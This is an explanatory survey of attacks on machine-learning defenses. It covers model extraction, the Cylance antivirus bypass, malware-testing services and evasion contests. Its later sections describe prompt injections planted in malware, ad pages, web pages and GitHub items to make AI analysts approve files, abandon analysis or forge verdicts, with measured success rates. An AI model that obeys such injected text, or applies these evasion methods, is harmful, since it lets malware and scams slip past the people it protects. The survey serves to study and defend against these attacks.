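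A linear classifier has a flat boundary between the inputs it flags and those it accepts. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to many curved boundaries. The result requires only that either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its members, as a ball does but a doughnut doesn't. Some anomaly detectors qualify because they accept everything within a certain distance of normal behavior and flag the rest.

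If costs add up feature by feature, as in Lowd and Meek's formula, the attacker can get within any factor 1+ε of the minimum cost with polynomially many queries. Recovering a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker only needs to find one low-cost input that the classifier accepts.

*Classifier Evasion*, a position paper on open problems by Nelson and his co-authors, points out that evading a classifier does not always take fewer queries than copying it. For linear classifiers, near-optimal evasion takes as many queries as fully recovering the boundary. The spammer who needed only 50 tests was willing to send any version that got through. It is much harder to guarantee a version nearly as good for the spammer as any that would get through.

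Polynomial query counts also vary widely in practice. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, and an attacker knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to get within 10% of it. If the flagged inputs form the convex set, a method given by Nelson and colleagues needs at most 140,000 queries, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 10,000. If the accepted inputs form the convex set, as in those anomaly detectors, the number of queries needed by the best general method they knew of grows with the fifth power of the number of features. For 10,000 features that is on the order of 10^20 queries, which makes the method impractical for a real attacker.

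The result also depends on how the attacker measures distance from the ideal input, which the defender doesn't control. If the attacker uses straight-line distance and the flagged inputs form the convex set, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed approximation factor.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from labeled examples, an attacker can efficiently copy it as precisely as they like. This covers almost any classifier a defender is likely to use. An attacker who collects enough of the classifier's decisions can run the defender's learning method on them. The attacker's task is in one way easier than the defender's, because the decisions come from a rule that the method can represent exactly. The copy becomes imperfect, however, if the defender switches randomly between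 classifiers.

That is bad for secrecy, but the precision in this theorem is an average over ordinary inputs, and a disguised attack is not an ordinary input. Lowd and Meek's classifier that accepts only two inputs is very easy to copy by this measure, because a copy that flagged everything would almost always agree with it. That copy would not help an attacker find the second accepted input.

### Scores and labels

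A system gives away more if it shows its score as well as its decision. A score with 16 significant digits can carry up to about 53 bits of information. In 2016, Amazon's prediction service returned scores with that many digits. The other commercial services examined in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also returned detailed scores.

Researchers trained models on public or synthetic data and tried to copy each one using only its answers. A two-class linear model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, the weights and the threshold. If the model returns a score with each answer, each score gives the attacker one equation, so d + 1 scores are enough to solve for all the unknowns. The researchers then repeated the attack with the scores hidden, leaving only the yes-or-no answers.

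| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Linear, more than two classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

Copies made from scores gave the same label as the original on at least 99.9% of tested inputs. With labels alone, copies of linear models matched on more than 99%, and copies of neural networks on 98% to 99%. Hiding the scores didn't prevent copying, but it meant attackers needed 20 to 100 times as many queries.

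The team also copied models through the real services, using its own accounts. On Amazon, it spent 15 cents on 1,485 queries to copy a model that predicted people's income, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. The models were small even for 2016 and belonged to the researchers, so the price is a poor guide to what copying a large commercial system would cost.

More recent work on language models shows the same pattern. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) found that attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the model's answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities it assigned to its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

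### Recovering a network from its labels

The label-only copies of neural networks in 2016 were approximations. Cryptographers have since tried to recover the actual weights, treating them like a secret key. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reported the first practical demonstration from labels alone, though the method required too much computation for networks with many neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then proposed a method whose computation was supposed to grow only polynomially.

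Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the effort needed to extract a network from its labels alone sometimes grows much faster than polynomially. A single neuron that is active for almost every input can stop the recovery, and finding an input that leaves it inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed a way around the problem, and in 2026 they published the first complete label-only recovery of deep networks trained on real data (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*).

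The target networks sorted small images into ten classes and were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack took about 5 billion queries for each four-layer network and more than 100 billion for each six-layer one. At 1,000 queries a second, the attack would take about two months for each smaller network and over three years for each larger one.

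Each four-layer network has about 13,500 weights and other parameters. At 32 bits each, they total about 430,000 bits, so the attack used roughly 12,000 answers for each bit to be recovered. The bit count is only a lower limit on the number of answers an attacker needs, and the best known method may need far more. This attack also requires the attacker to know the network's layout and be able to submit any numbers as input.

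### What real systems change

Keeping a linear classifier's weights secret does not stop an attacker who can keep querying it. Secrecy forces the attacker to make queries, but the theorems require few of them, partly because they assume the attacker has advantages that a real defender can withhold.

The first advantage is unlimited queries. Sending many queries takes resources and arouses suspicion, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, and their own method would be conspicuous because its queries are all variations on the intended attack. But a limit on queries protects the weights better than it protects against evasion. An attacker allowed 100 yes-or-no answers gains at most 100 bits, far fewer than the 80,000 needed to recover the invented filter's weights. If one in 50 disguised messages gets through, however, 100 tests give a spammer an 87% chance of finding one that does.

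The theorems also assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any combination of their values. But a spammer can only submit actual emails, and some combinations can't occur in an email. This may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because although Lowd and Meek's method fails when a service converts raw inputs into features itself, Tramèr and colleagues could still train copies of linear models about as accurately in that situation, using labels alone.

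A real target may also change during the attack. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to defeat a classifier today would "be of any use tomorrow" if the defender kept retraining it. Retraining a spam filter on the attacker's probes could make it block legitimate mail, as retraining on padded spam did, and that might suit the attacker just as well.

Finally, the attacker in the theorems always gets an immediate and truthful answer. A silent monitor with no visible consequences gives the attacker zero bits, and Facebook's varying responses to spam are hard to interpret. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) note that label-only attacks depend on the model always responding, so a defense can disrupt them by refusing to answer or misleading the attacker. Such defenses helped in their experiments on image classifiers, but attackers who adjusted to the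 responses got past any defense that didn't adapt too.

All these departures make the attacker's job harder than the theorems suggest, but real attackers also have outside knowledge, which the theorems leave out. A spammer can make informed guesses about which words look legitimate without sending any test messages, and can query a surrogate classifier without limit. Nelson and colleagues listed how much a surrogate reveals about the real classifier as an open question.

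## What happened when attackers could test against their own copy of an antivirus program?

An antivirus program has to run on its customers' computers, so selling it also puts it within reach of attackers. The vendor can withhold the source code and training data, but anyone with a copy that works offline can query it without limit and get truthful answers, as assumed in the theorems.

A vendor can limit how much a copy helps an attacker by doing part of the scoring on its own servers, where it can watch for suspicious queries, and by sending out updates that make the attacker's findings obsolete. How long those findings stay useful depends on how often the detector changes.

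### The Cylance case

Cylance sold an antivirus program called CylancePROTECT that relied mainly on a neural network. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance trained the network on about a billion files, and the network used 4 million features of each file, such as its size and how random its contents were. The program scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless).

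Cylance advertised that its antivirus program needed few updates. In a test that the company commissioned, a version from 2015 detected malware that did not appear until 2016 and 2018. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, said that the company retrained its models only about every six months, and customers did not have to install the new version. Infrequent updates were convenient for customers, but they also meant that a disguise that worked on an attacker's copy would probably work on everyone else's for months. Spam filters, by contrast, had stayed effective by retraining often.

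On July 18, 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could disguise most malware from the antivirus program CylancePROTECT. They had bought a copy and reverse-engineered it. They also learned about the product from Cylance's patent filings and public talks, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*. The program recorded each file's score in a log that customers could read, so the researchers could see the scores and not just a yes-or-no verdict.

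Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the whole project took about a week, including writing it up. He and Zini had wanted to test a respected vendor that relied almost entirely on AI, and they chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain. Limiting who could get a copy apparently gave CrowdStrike some protection, at least from researchers who could pick another target.

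The weakness came from an attempt to reduce false positives. Cylance had put certain trusted programs on an approved list, and the model gave far too much weight to signs that a file resembled them. Those signs could outweigh everything malicious in the file. Adding them to WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, raised its score from −1,000, the worst possible, to 545. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy spam filter had also relied too heavily on a few features.

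Permeh acknowledged to Vice that this could happen. He said a model learns what harmless files look like, and it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that."

### How often the disguise worked

Reports of the success rate range from 50% to 100%. One of the main sources is a notice published on August 1, 2019, by the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software vulnerabilities.

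| Success rate | Files tested | Who ran the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The 10 most common malware programs of May 2019 | Skylight | SearchSecurity |
| Close to 90% | 384 malicious files | Skylight | SearchSecurity, SC Media |
| About 84% | 384 malicious files | Skylight | Vice |
| About 85% | Not specified | Skylight | CERT Coordination Center, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) |
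| 50% | Not specified | Cylance | CERT Coordination Center |

The first four figures all go back to Skylight, so they don't confirm one another. On 384 files, the gap between 84% and 90% is about 23 files. Cylance's 50% is the only separate measurement. Both Skylight and Cylance had an interest in the result.

The CERT Coordination Center considered the disagreement unimportant, because at either success rate an attacker would need little effort to find a disguise that worked. The rate matters even less to attackers who own a copy of the program, because even if the disguise fails on half of their files, they can test them all in private and send only the ones that work.

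Cylance objected to Skylight calling the method a "universal bypass", saying that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. If half of the disguised files failed in Cylance's own tests, "universal" was too strong. The point about a single component is less convincing, because Skylight also ran disguised malware on a machine with the full product switched on, and no other component stopped it.

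Skylight had not claimed that its method would work against every vendor's product. Ashkenazy thought that products from Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on AI to be at risk. He thought a few other AI-based products might have a similar weakness, but that attackers would probably need a different disguise to exploit it. He and Zini did not test any of these products.

### Three days to a patch

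Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing. Ashkenazy said he and Zini did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. But they withheld the name of the trusted software the model favored, to give Cylance time to respond, and later sent the company the technical details.

Cylance confirmed the problem on the day of the announcement and described its response on July 21. It had added controls to detect manipulated file features and keep them from affecting the score. It had also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

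By then Cylance had fixed the scoring on its own servers, but SC Media quoted the company as saying that customers' computers would get the new version over the next few days. According to CERT's notice, the patch was dated July 21, and any affected product that had connected to Cylance's services since then should have installed it automatically.

Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer. He thought Cylance could quickly block the specific disguise, but attackers would easily get around that fix. To remove the underlying bias, the company would have to choose different features, retrain the model and check it thoroughly. The bias also helped keep the product from flagging legitimate software. He doubted that Cylance could remove it without losing accuracy or bringing back those false positives. Permeh thought retraining would not take long.

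CERT expected Cylance's three changes to stop the disguise Skylight had used and to make similar ones harder to find, but said it was unclear whether they would stop every easy method of evasion. CERT did not report any test of the repaired product in its notice.

CERT expected other weaknesses to remain because attackers had repeatedly fooled neural networks with a similar structure in other fields, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. It also thought that the features Cylance had kept "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". This was an argument by analogy, as CERT partly acknowledged when it said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made detectors as easy to fool as those other networks. Programs differ from pictures in that a careless change can stop them from running.

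CERT also warned that Skylight's way of studying the product would probably work on other products that used machine learning. It advised vendors to combine machine learning with older methods, including signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Skylight recommended the same combination, though it said vendors would then have to maintain several detection systems and could no longer promise that updates would be rare.

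### Testing as a criminal service

The Cylance case involved researchers, and none of these reports describes a criminal using their method. Criminals had a simpler option in counter-antivirus services, which test malware against many antivirus programs for a fee. Criminals want to test against as many as possible because they usually don't know which one a victim has.

The largest known service was Scan4You, which Ruslans Bondars ran from Latvia with Jurijs Martisevs. It checked files against many antivirus programs, as legitimate scanning services do. Legitimate services share what they learn with antivirus companies, which would expose a criminal's malware, but Scan4You promised its customers that it would not share anything. Judge Diaz (2020), in *United States of America v. Ruslans Bondars*, called this anonymity the service's "key feature".

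Scan4You had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware there and then used it to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American stores, which cost one retailer about $292 million. The developer of the Citadel malware connected Scan4You to Citadel's toolkit so that users could run checks without visiting the website. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses.

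A jury in Virginia convicted Bondars in 2018 of two conspiracies and of aiding computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding wire fraud. The trial court sentenced him to 14 years in prison and found that losses totaled $20.5 billion. He appealed, arguing that he had built a legitimate service and knew nothing of any customer's plans, but the appeal court upheld the convictions in January 2020. Diaz wrote that Bondars and Martisevs had advertised on hacking forums, hidden their identities and used Scan4You to develop malware of their own.

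The trial established that criminals behind very damaging attacks had used Scan4You, but it is much harder to say how much damage the testing caused. The court arrived at its figure of $20.5 billion for sentencing, and it is not an estimate of the harm that would have been avoided without Scan4You. The two attacks that the Department of Justice singled out cost about $800 million between them, a small part of that figure, and some of the malware might have succeeded without any testing.

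### What the testers gave away

Scan4You's customers were less hidden than they thought. The antivirus company Trend Micro, whose products the service used, had been studying it since 2012 and gave some of its findings to the FBI. *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that the operators had stopped Trend Micro's software from reporting which files it scanned. But Scan4You also let customers check whether antivirus companies had marked their web addresses as dangerous, and those checks went to Trend Micro's servers.

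Malware authors usually ran these checks just before starting a new campaign, so Trend Micro could see which addresses they were about to use and in many cases blocked them in advance. Two other large services, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, had the same leak. The vendor could see the attackers' plans only through the part of the defense that needed its servers, because the part that ran on the customer's machine sent nothing back.

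Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the arrests of Bondars and Martisevs. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's users to move to VirusCheckMate, which it considered the only major service left, but saw no significant growth in web address checks there. It concluded that most of these users had stopped using such public services.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. Trend Micro could see only the address checks, so it would have missed anyone who moved to a service that tested only files or who tested on their own copies of antivirus programs. Attackers also had at least one other group of testing sites available. Criminals had been using that group, AVCheck and three related sites, for more than a decade when US authorities seized it in 2025, The Record reported in *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*.

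The Netherlands Police reported in *Key service for malware developers taken offline* that suspects in Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware services, commonly used services like AVCheck. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that investigators had made undercover purchases from the seized sites and confirmed that they were designed for crime.

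The other three sites offered "crypting", altering malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognize. A customer could disguise a file with one service and check the result with another. Such services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wanted. Even the highest price was far below the losses in the Scan4You case.

The most specific allegations are about one of the crypting sites, Cryptor.biz. In court filings quoted by The Record, the FBI said that people behind the Ryuk ransomware had used the site and that it had come up in at least 37 other investigations. These allegations are little help in judging the scale of AVCheck itself. They also come from applications for seizure warrants, and no jury has tested them, whereas a jury did test the evidence against Bondars.

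The Dutch police tried to deter AVCheck's customers as well as shut it down. They put up a fake login page that warned users, and they worked with antivirus companies, whose software such services misuse. The investigation also produced evidence about AVCheck's operators and users.

In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on suspicion of operating AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the takedown.

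### A contest with the models handed out

Three weeks after the Cylance announcement, Endgame, another antivirus company with its own detector, invited people to attack machine-learning detectors. Endgame had long argued that there was "no security by obscurity". In *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, it explained the contest and said that the timing had nothing to do with Cylance.

In August 2019, contestants received 50 malicious files and three detection models, including the code and learned weights. They had to alter the files so that the models accepted them but the files still worked as malware. Each file earned one point for each model it evaded, for a maximum of 150. The winner had to publish the solution to collect the prize, a graphics card.

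MRG Effitas, the testing company that hosted the contest, reports in *Machine learning evasion contest* that about 70 people registered and 11 of them got at least one file past at least one model. Two people reached 150 points within hours of each other, less than three weeks after the start. Many registrants may never have made a serious attempt, so 11 out of 70 is a poor measure of how difficult the contest was.

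Endgame warned that the models were not fit for commercial use. It had trained them on comparatively little data, and they lacked the lists of known good and bad files that real products have. It had also set the thresholds low enough for every model to catch all 50 original files. At those settings, two models wrongly flagged more than half of harmless files. Low thresholds make a model harder to evade, but two contestants still got all 50 files past the models, even at settings that flagged far more files than any customer would tolerate.

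The published solutions showed defenders what had worked, and MRG Effitas used them to test the altered files against commercial products. Traditional signatures still caught most of the files that contestants had altered in one common way. Some other alterations also fooled commercial machine-learning products, so attackers could use the published solutions to learn about products whose designs were still secret. MRG Effitas concluded that vendors should combine several methods, which would make evasion harder but not impossible and would probably cause more false positives.

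### When two of the models were secret

The organizers ran the contest again in 2020 and kept two of the three models hidden from the attackers. This time outside teams had supplied the hidden models through a separate contest for defenders, which received only two valid entries. If attackers tied, the one who had used the fewest queries would win.

The limit on queries changed how contestants behaved. They submitted files much more slowly and seemed cautious, one of the organizers wrote in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). Together they made 5,654 checks, less than a tenth as many as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer had needed to find the best words.

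About 60 people registered for the contest, and 5 got past at least one model, compared with 11 of about 70 the year before. Secrecy may have contributed to the drop, but the models and the scoring had also changed, and both numbers are small. For the last five days, an error let the system accept altered files that no longer worked, and the apparent winner lost first place when the organizers noticed.

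Fabricio Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil won the prize, having got their files past all three models before the error appeared. But they had built one of the two hidden models themselves, so only the other was secret from them. That model, from a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, won the defenders' contest.

*Against All Odds* (2020) describes the German team's system, which combined several classifiers with measures against the "semantic gap", the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what the program does. The system also had a stateful defense, which considered earlier submissions when judging a new one. The team reported that the system had resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers, although the Brazilian pair eventually got past it.

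Independent attacks gave the designers a better test than they could have run alone. But part of what the designers learned is hard to apply to a program on a customer's machine, because a stateful defense needs a record of an attacker's attempts. An attacker who controls the copy may be able to erase that record or start again with a fresh copy.

### How antivirus programs hold up

The organizer of the 2020 contest also tested ten of the original malware files against a large set of commercial antivirus products. On average, 79% of the products detected each file. The average fell to 62% for the versions altered by the winning team, which had studied the contest models. It was lower still, at 53%, when the organizer altered the files with an everyday program, without targeting any particular model.

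CUJO AI cautioned against relying too heavily on such comparisons. Ten files is a small sample, and such a scan does not fully reproduce how a product behaves on a customer's computer, where it may also stop malware that has started to run. Some products flagged an altered file after missing the original.

Those results are six years old, and vendors have had time to retrain their models many times since. But criminals were still paying AVCheck in 2025 to find out whether their malware would be caught, which suggests that antivirus programs were still catching new malware and that testing still helped criminals evade them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* showed that researchers could also still evade a working product that year.

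## Do attackers act on guesses about defenses they have never tested?

AVCheck's customers could test their malware before releasing it, but many attackers cannot buy or query the defense they face, or don't think testing is worth the trouble. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers mostly get by with simple tricks and guesswork. Researchers more often study attackers who calculate the best change to make, for example from a neural network's gradient.

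The paper's main evidence is the set of 100 phishing pages that seemed designed to confuse a commercial detector. None of the tricks needed any mathematics, and many pages combined several of them. Besides restyling, blurring and cropping, phishers left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Anyone who suspects that software checks for a logo could think of removing it, though a missing logo may also just be a sign of carelessness.

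The team attributed the phishers' choices to cost. A single spam post earns almost nothing, for example, so a spammer has to send a great many and can't afford to perfect each one. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 Twitter discussion that the paper reproduces. He said the expensive part of such an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no telltale marks, not the mathematics. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale.

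Battista Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns*, replied that this research was never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product. He thought it was useful because it showed that models do not learn what people expect them to. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin was worried about large campaigns, while academic papers tend to cover subtle attacks on a few targets.

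### Skill as a substitute for testing

A 2021 contest showed how far an expert can get with little testing. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven hidden detectors would accept them. The detectors returned a probability that each page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
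|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

Checking every page once against every detector took 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five full rounds of checks would take. They relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages are built. The fourth team seems to have automated its search, which took far more queries but probably less human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days, while the winners were two people who took until the last day.

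An expert can also guess correctly how a system works without seeing inside it. The same paper describes how Nassi and colleagues guessed that self-driving cars are often tuned to react strongly to human silhouettes. They then showed that real cars stopped for flat images of people.

### What the phishing study could not see

The phishing study covered one company's detector, one month and the 40 most heavily targeted domains. It also left out every page the detector had confidently accepted, so it would have missed a phisher who had calculated a very effective disguise. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks are common but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Its last line includes the caveat that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients".

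Attackers can avoid gradients and still rely on testing rather than guessing. The attacker in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* who makes random changes still needs to see the detector's responses, as did the contestants in 2021. The phishers may have guessed once, or they may have watched which of their pages were blocklisted.

A reviewer of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues objected to studying attackers with limited knowledge if the defense works only because those attackers don't know how it operates. The researchers agreed that a defense that also stops fully informed attackers would be better. They replied that most real attackers are not fully informed, so a defense that stops the likely ones is still worth having.

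### Text written for an AI analyst

Since 2025, some attackers have left much clearer evidence of their guesses. Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. A language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads, in the hope that the system will treat it as an instruction. A phishing page may lack a logo by accident, but text addressed to an AI is useful only if an AI reads it, so its presence shows that the author suspected one would.

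In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a piece of malware, named Skynet by its author, to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the file contained a prompt injection meant to make an AI model judge it safe. The malware's author seems to have assumed that a model would read the code, obey text inside it and make the final decision on whether the file was dangerous.

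The injection failed when Check Point's researchers gave the file to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both carried on with the analysis. This was a small test, but the researchers thought the attempt was probably not close to working. They could only speculate about why the author had included it. The malware looked half-finished and displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere, so it may have been an experiment.

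Skynet also made six checks for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use to study malware safely. This kind of guess is older, and malware authors have had years to learn what such machines look like. They know much less about how security companies use language models. Check Point Research expected attempts against AI systems that analyze malware to become more numerous and more sophisticated, as attempts against virtual machines had.

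### Making the analyst stop

Some later malware authors tried to stop the analysis instead of dictating its result. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (June 2026), describes spyware that opened with fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The text was in a comment, a part of the code that the computer skips, so it did not affect how the spyware ran.

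This author did not need to know anything about a particular security company, because it is public knowledge that chatbots refuse some requests about weapons. The author apparently hoped that an AI analyst built on the same kind of model would refuse too. The trick also requires the analyst to read the file from the top without marking it as untrusted, and the security company to let a file through when the analysis fails. According to the analysis Schneier quoted, the trick could work on such "weak pipelines", but it included no case in which the trick had worked.

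SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a more elaborate attempt from the same month. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, judged with high confidence that the Mac malware belongs to a group of programs aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages, mostly about technical failures, that imitate the format in which an AI analysis tool might receive its own instructions. SentinelLABS thinks the aim was to make an AI agent's session appear to be failing, so that the agent would abandon or shorten its analysis.

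Gaslight's author assumed more than Skynet's did. Gaslight's messages would be most convincing to a tool that used a similar format, and the attacker would have to benefit when the tool gave up. SentinelLABS does not say where the author learned the format, which may have come from a specific product, a tool that anyone can download, or a guess about how most such tools work.

SentinelLABS explained the purpose of the messages but did not show that they had ever worked. When it published, the ordinary antivirus engines on VirusTotal still did not detect the file. This does not show that the injection worked, because engines that match patterns in code do not follow instructions in text. They may have missed the file because it was new.

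SentinelLABS mentions two related cases. The Hades malware, which may be the spyware Schneier wrote about, also opens with a fake header. Leaked code from Shai-Hulud contained text intended to stop Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, from analyzing it. Each relied on a single piece of text, whereas Gaslight used 38.

### A scam page for an automated ad reviewer

Companies that sell advertising space may use AI to check ads before showing them. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a page that seemed designed to get past such a check. The page advertised military glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 prompt injections, all meant to get the ad approved.

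The number of attempts suggests that the author did not know what kind of reviewer to expect. They hid the same message in many ways and in several languages, so a filter that caught most versions might still miss one. By comparison, about three-quarters of the pages with injected text that Unit 42 found contained only one injection. The scam page's author also labeled the attempts as numbered layers, which looks more like a systematic trial than a hunch.

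An advertiser could test such a page by submitting it and seeing whether the ad appeared, but Unit 42 doesn't report whether this advertiser did. Unit 42 calls the case the first real "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but then says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use, so the evidence shows only that someone tried.

A small share of the cases Unit 42 found aimed to get past content moderation. Unit 42 gives the share as 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in a description of its chart, and the chart's shares add up to nearly 100% only with the higher figure. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output.

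### Guesses scattered across the web

In a survey published in April 2026, Google looked for injected text in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people check what was left. Most of the injected text was pranks, business promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or destroy files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found little use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

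The people who wrote this text could assume very little about their targets except that some AI system would probably read the page eventually. Google did not measure whether any of the text worked. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 but published no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.

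Forcepoint, another security company, published findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organized tools. One widely distributed text seemed to be a test, possibly so that attackers could find out which AI systems were vulnerable, rather than just guess, before a more serious attack.

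| Attempt | What the author seems to have assumed | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet, June 2025 | An AI model reads the code, obeys text in it and decides the verdict | Failed against both models tested |
| Scam ad, December 2025 | An AI reviews ads, and one of many disguises will reach it | None, only intent |
| Injected text on the web, surveyed to February 2026 | Some AI system will read the page | Not measured by Google |
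| Spyware with weapons text, June 2026 | An AI reads the top of the file and refuses to continue | None, only intent |
| macOS.Gaslight, June 2026 | An AI agent accepts messages in a familiar format and gives up | None, only intent |

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did measure whether such text works. They and a fourth researcher, Pellegrino, found 15,387 injections, most of them in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. They searched for known phrases, which would tend to find copies of known templates and miss original ones, so the real variety is probably greater.

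Few of these authors seem to have revised their guesses. About two-thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Many authors were not attackers in the usual sense, since more than 4,000 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work and about 3,000 were meant to expose AI bots.

The researchers chose 100 different injections and asked 13 language models to summarize four versions of each page containing them. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Summarizing a page is easier than reviewing malware, and none of the models had the extra protections a real product might have.

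### Attackers who did their reading first

Some attackers use public information instead of guessing. Software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, increasingly use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. Anyone with an account can write text that these agents read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments for text hidden from human readers but visible to an AI.

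Researchers found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output labels, which the attackers could have learned only from the project's published files. Another 19 addressed any AI agent that read the text. Most of the agents were there to help with the work, not to guard against attackers, but eight attacks tried to forge the verdict of an AI that screens or sorts submissions. Those eight are the closest examples of trying to evade a hidden defense.

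To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed them on five recent models with imitation tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out 8 of the 43 at least in part. Four of those 8 tried to forge a verdict, out of 8 such attempts among the 43. A project that screens thousands of submissions has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so a model like Luna may be a realistic target.

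Researching the target did not clearly help attackers. At least five of the eight successful attacks named none of the agent's internal details. But the replay may understate the value of knowing those details, because the researchers used generic instructions in place of each project's own. Each model also had only one chance to respond to each attack.

Six of the 43 attacks were designed to send data to services that record incoming requests, so the attacker would find out if an agent obeyed. These attacks were therefore probes as well as guesses. Security researchers often use the same services to prove that an attack works, and some of the 43 may have been their tests.

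### Why a poor guess can be worth making

Acting on a guess takes very little effort. An attacker writes the injected text in a malware file once, and every copy of the file includes it. An attack posted on GitHub can also stay online for a long time before it is read. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some months after they were posted. Only one of the projects under attack had removed the text.

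Whether the guess is worthwhile depends mainly on what would have happened without it. Suppose a file has a chance s of getting past a defense on its own. Adding the text rescues a file that the defense would have blocked with probability p, and gives away a file that would have got through with probability q. The text then changes the attacker's overall chance of success by

(1 − s) × p − s × q

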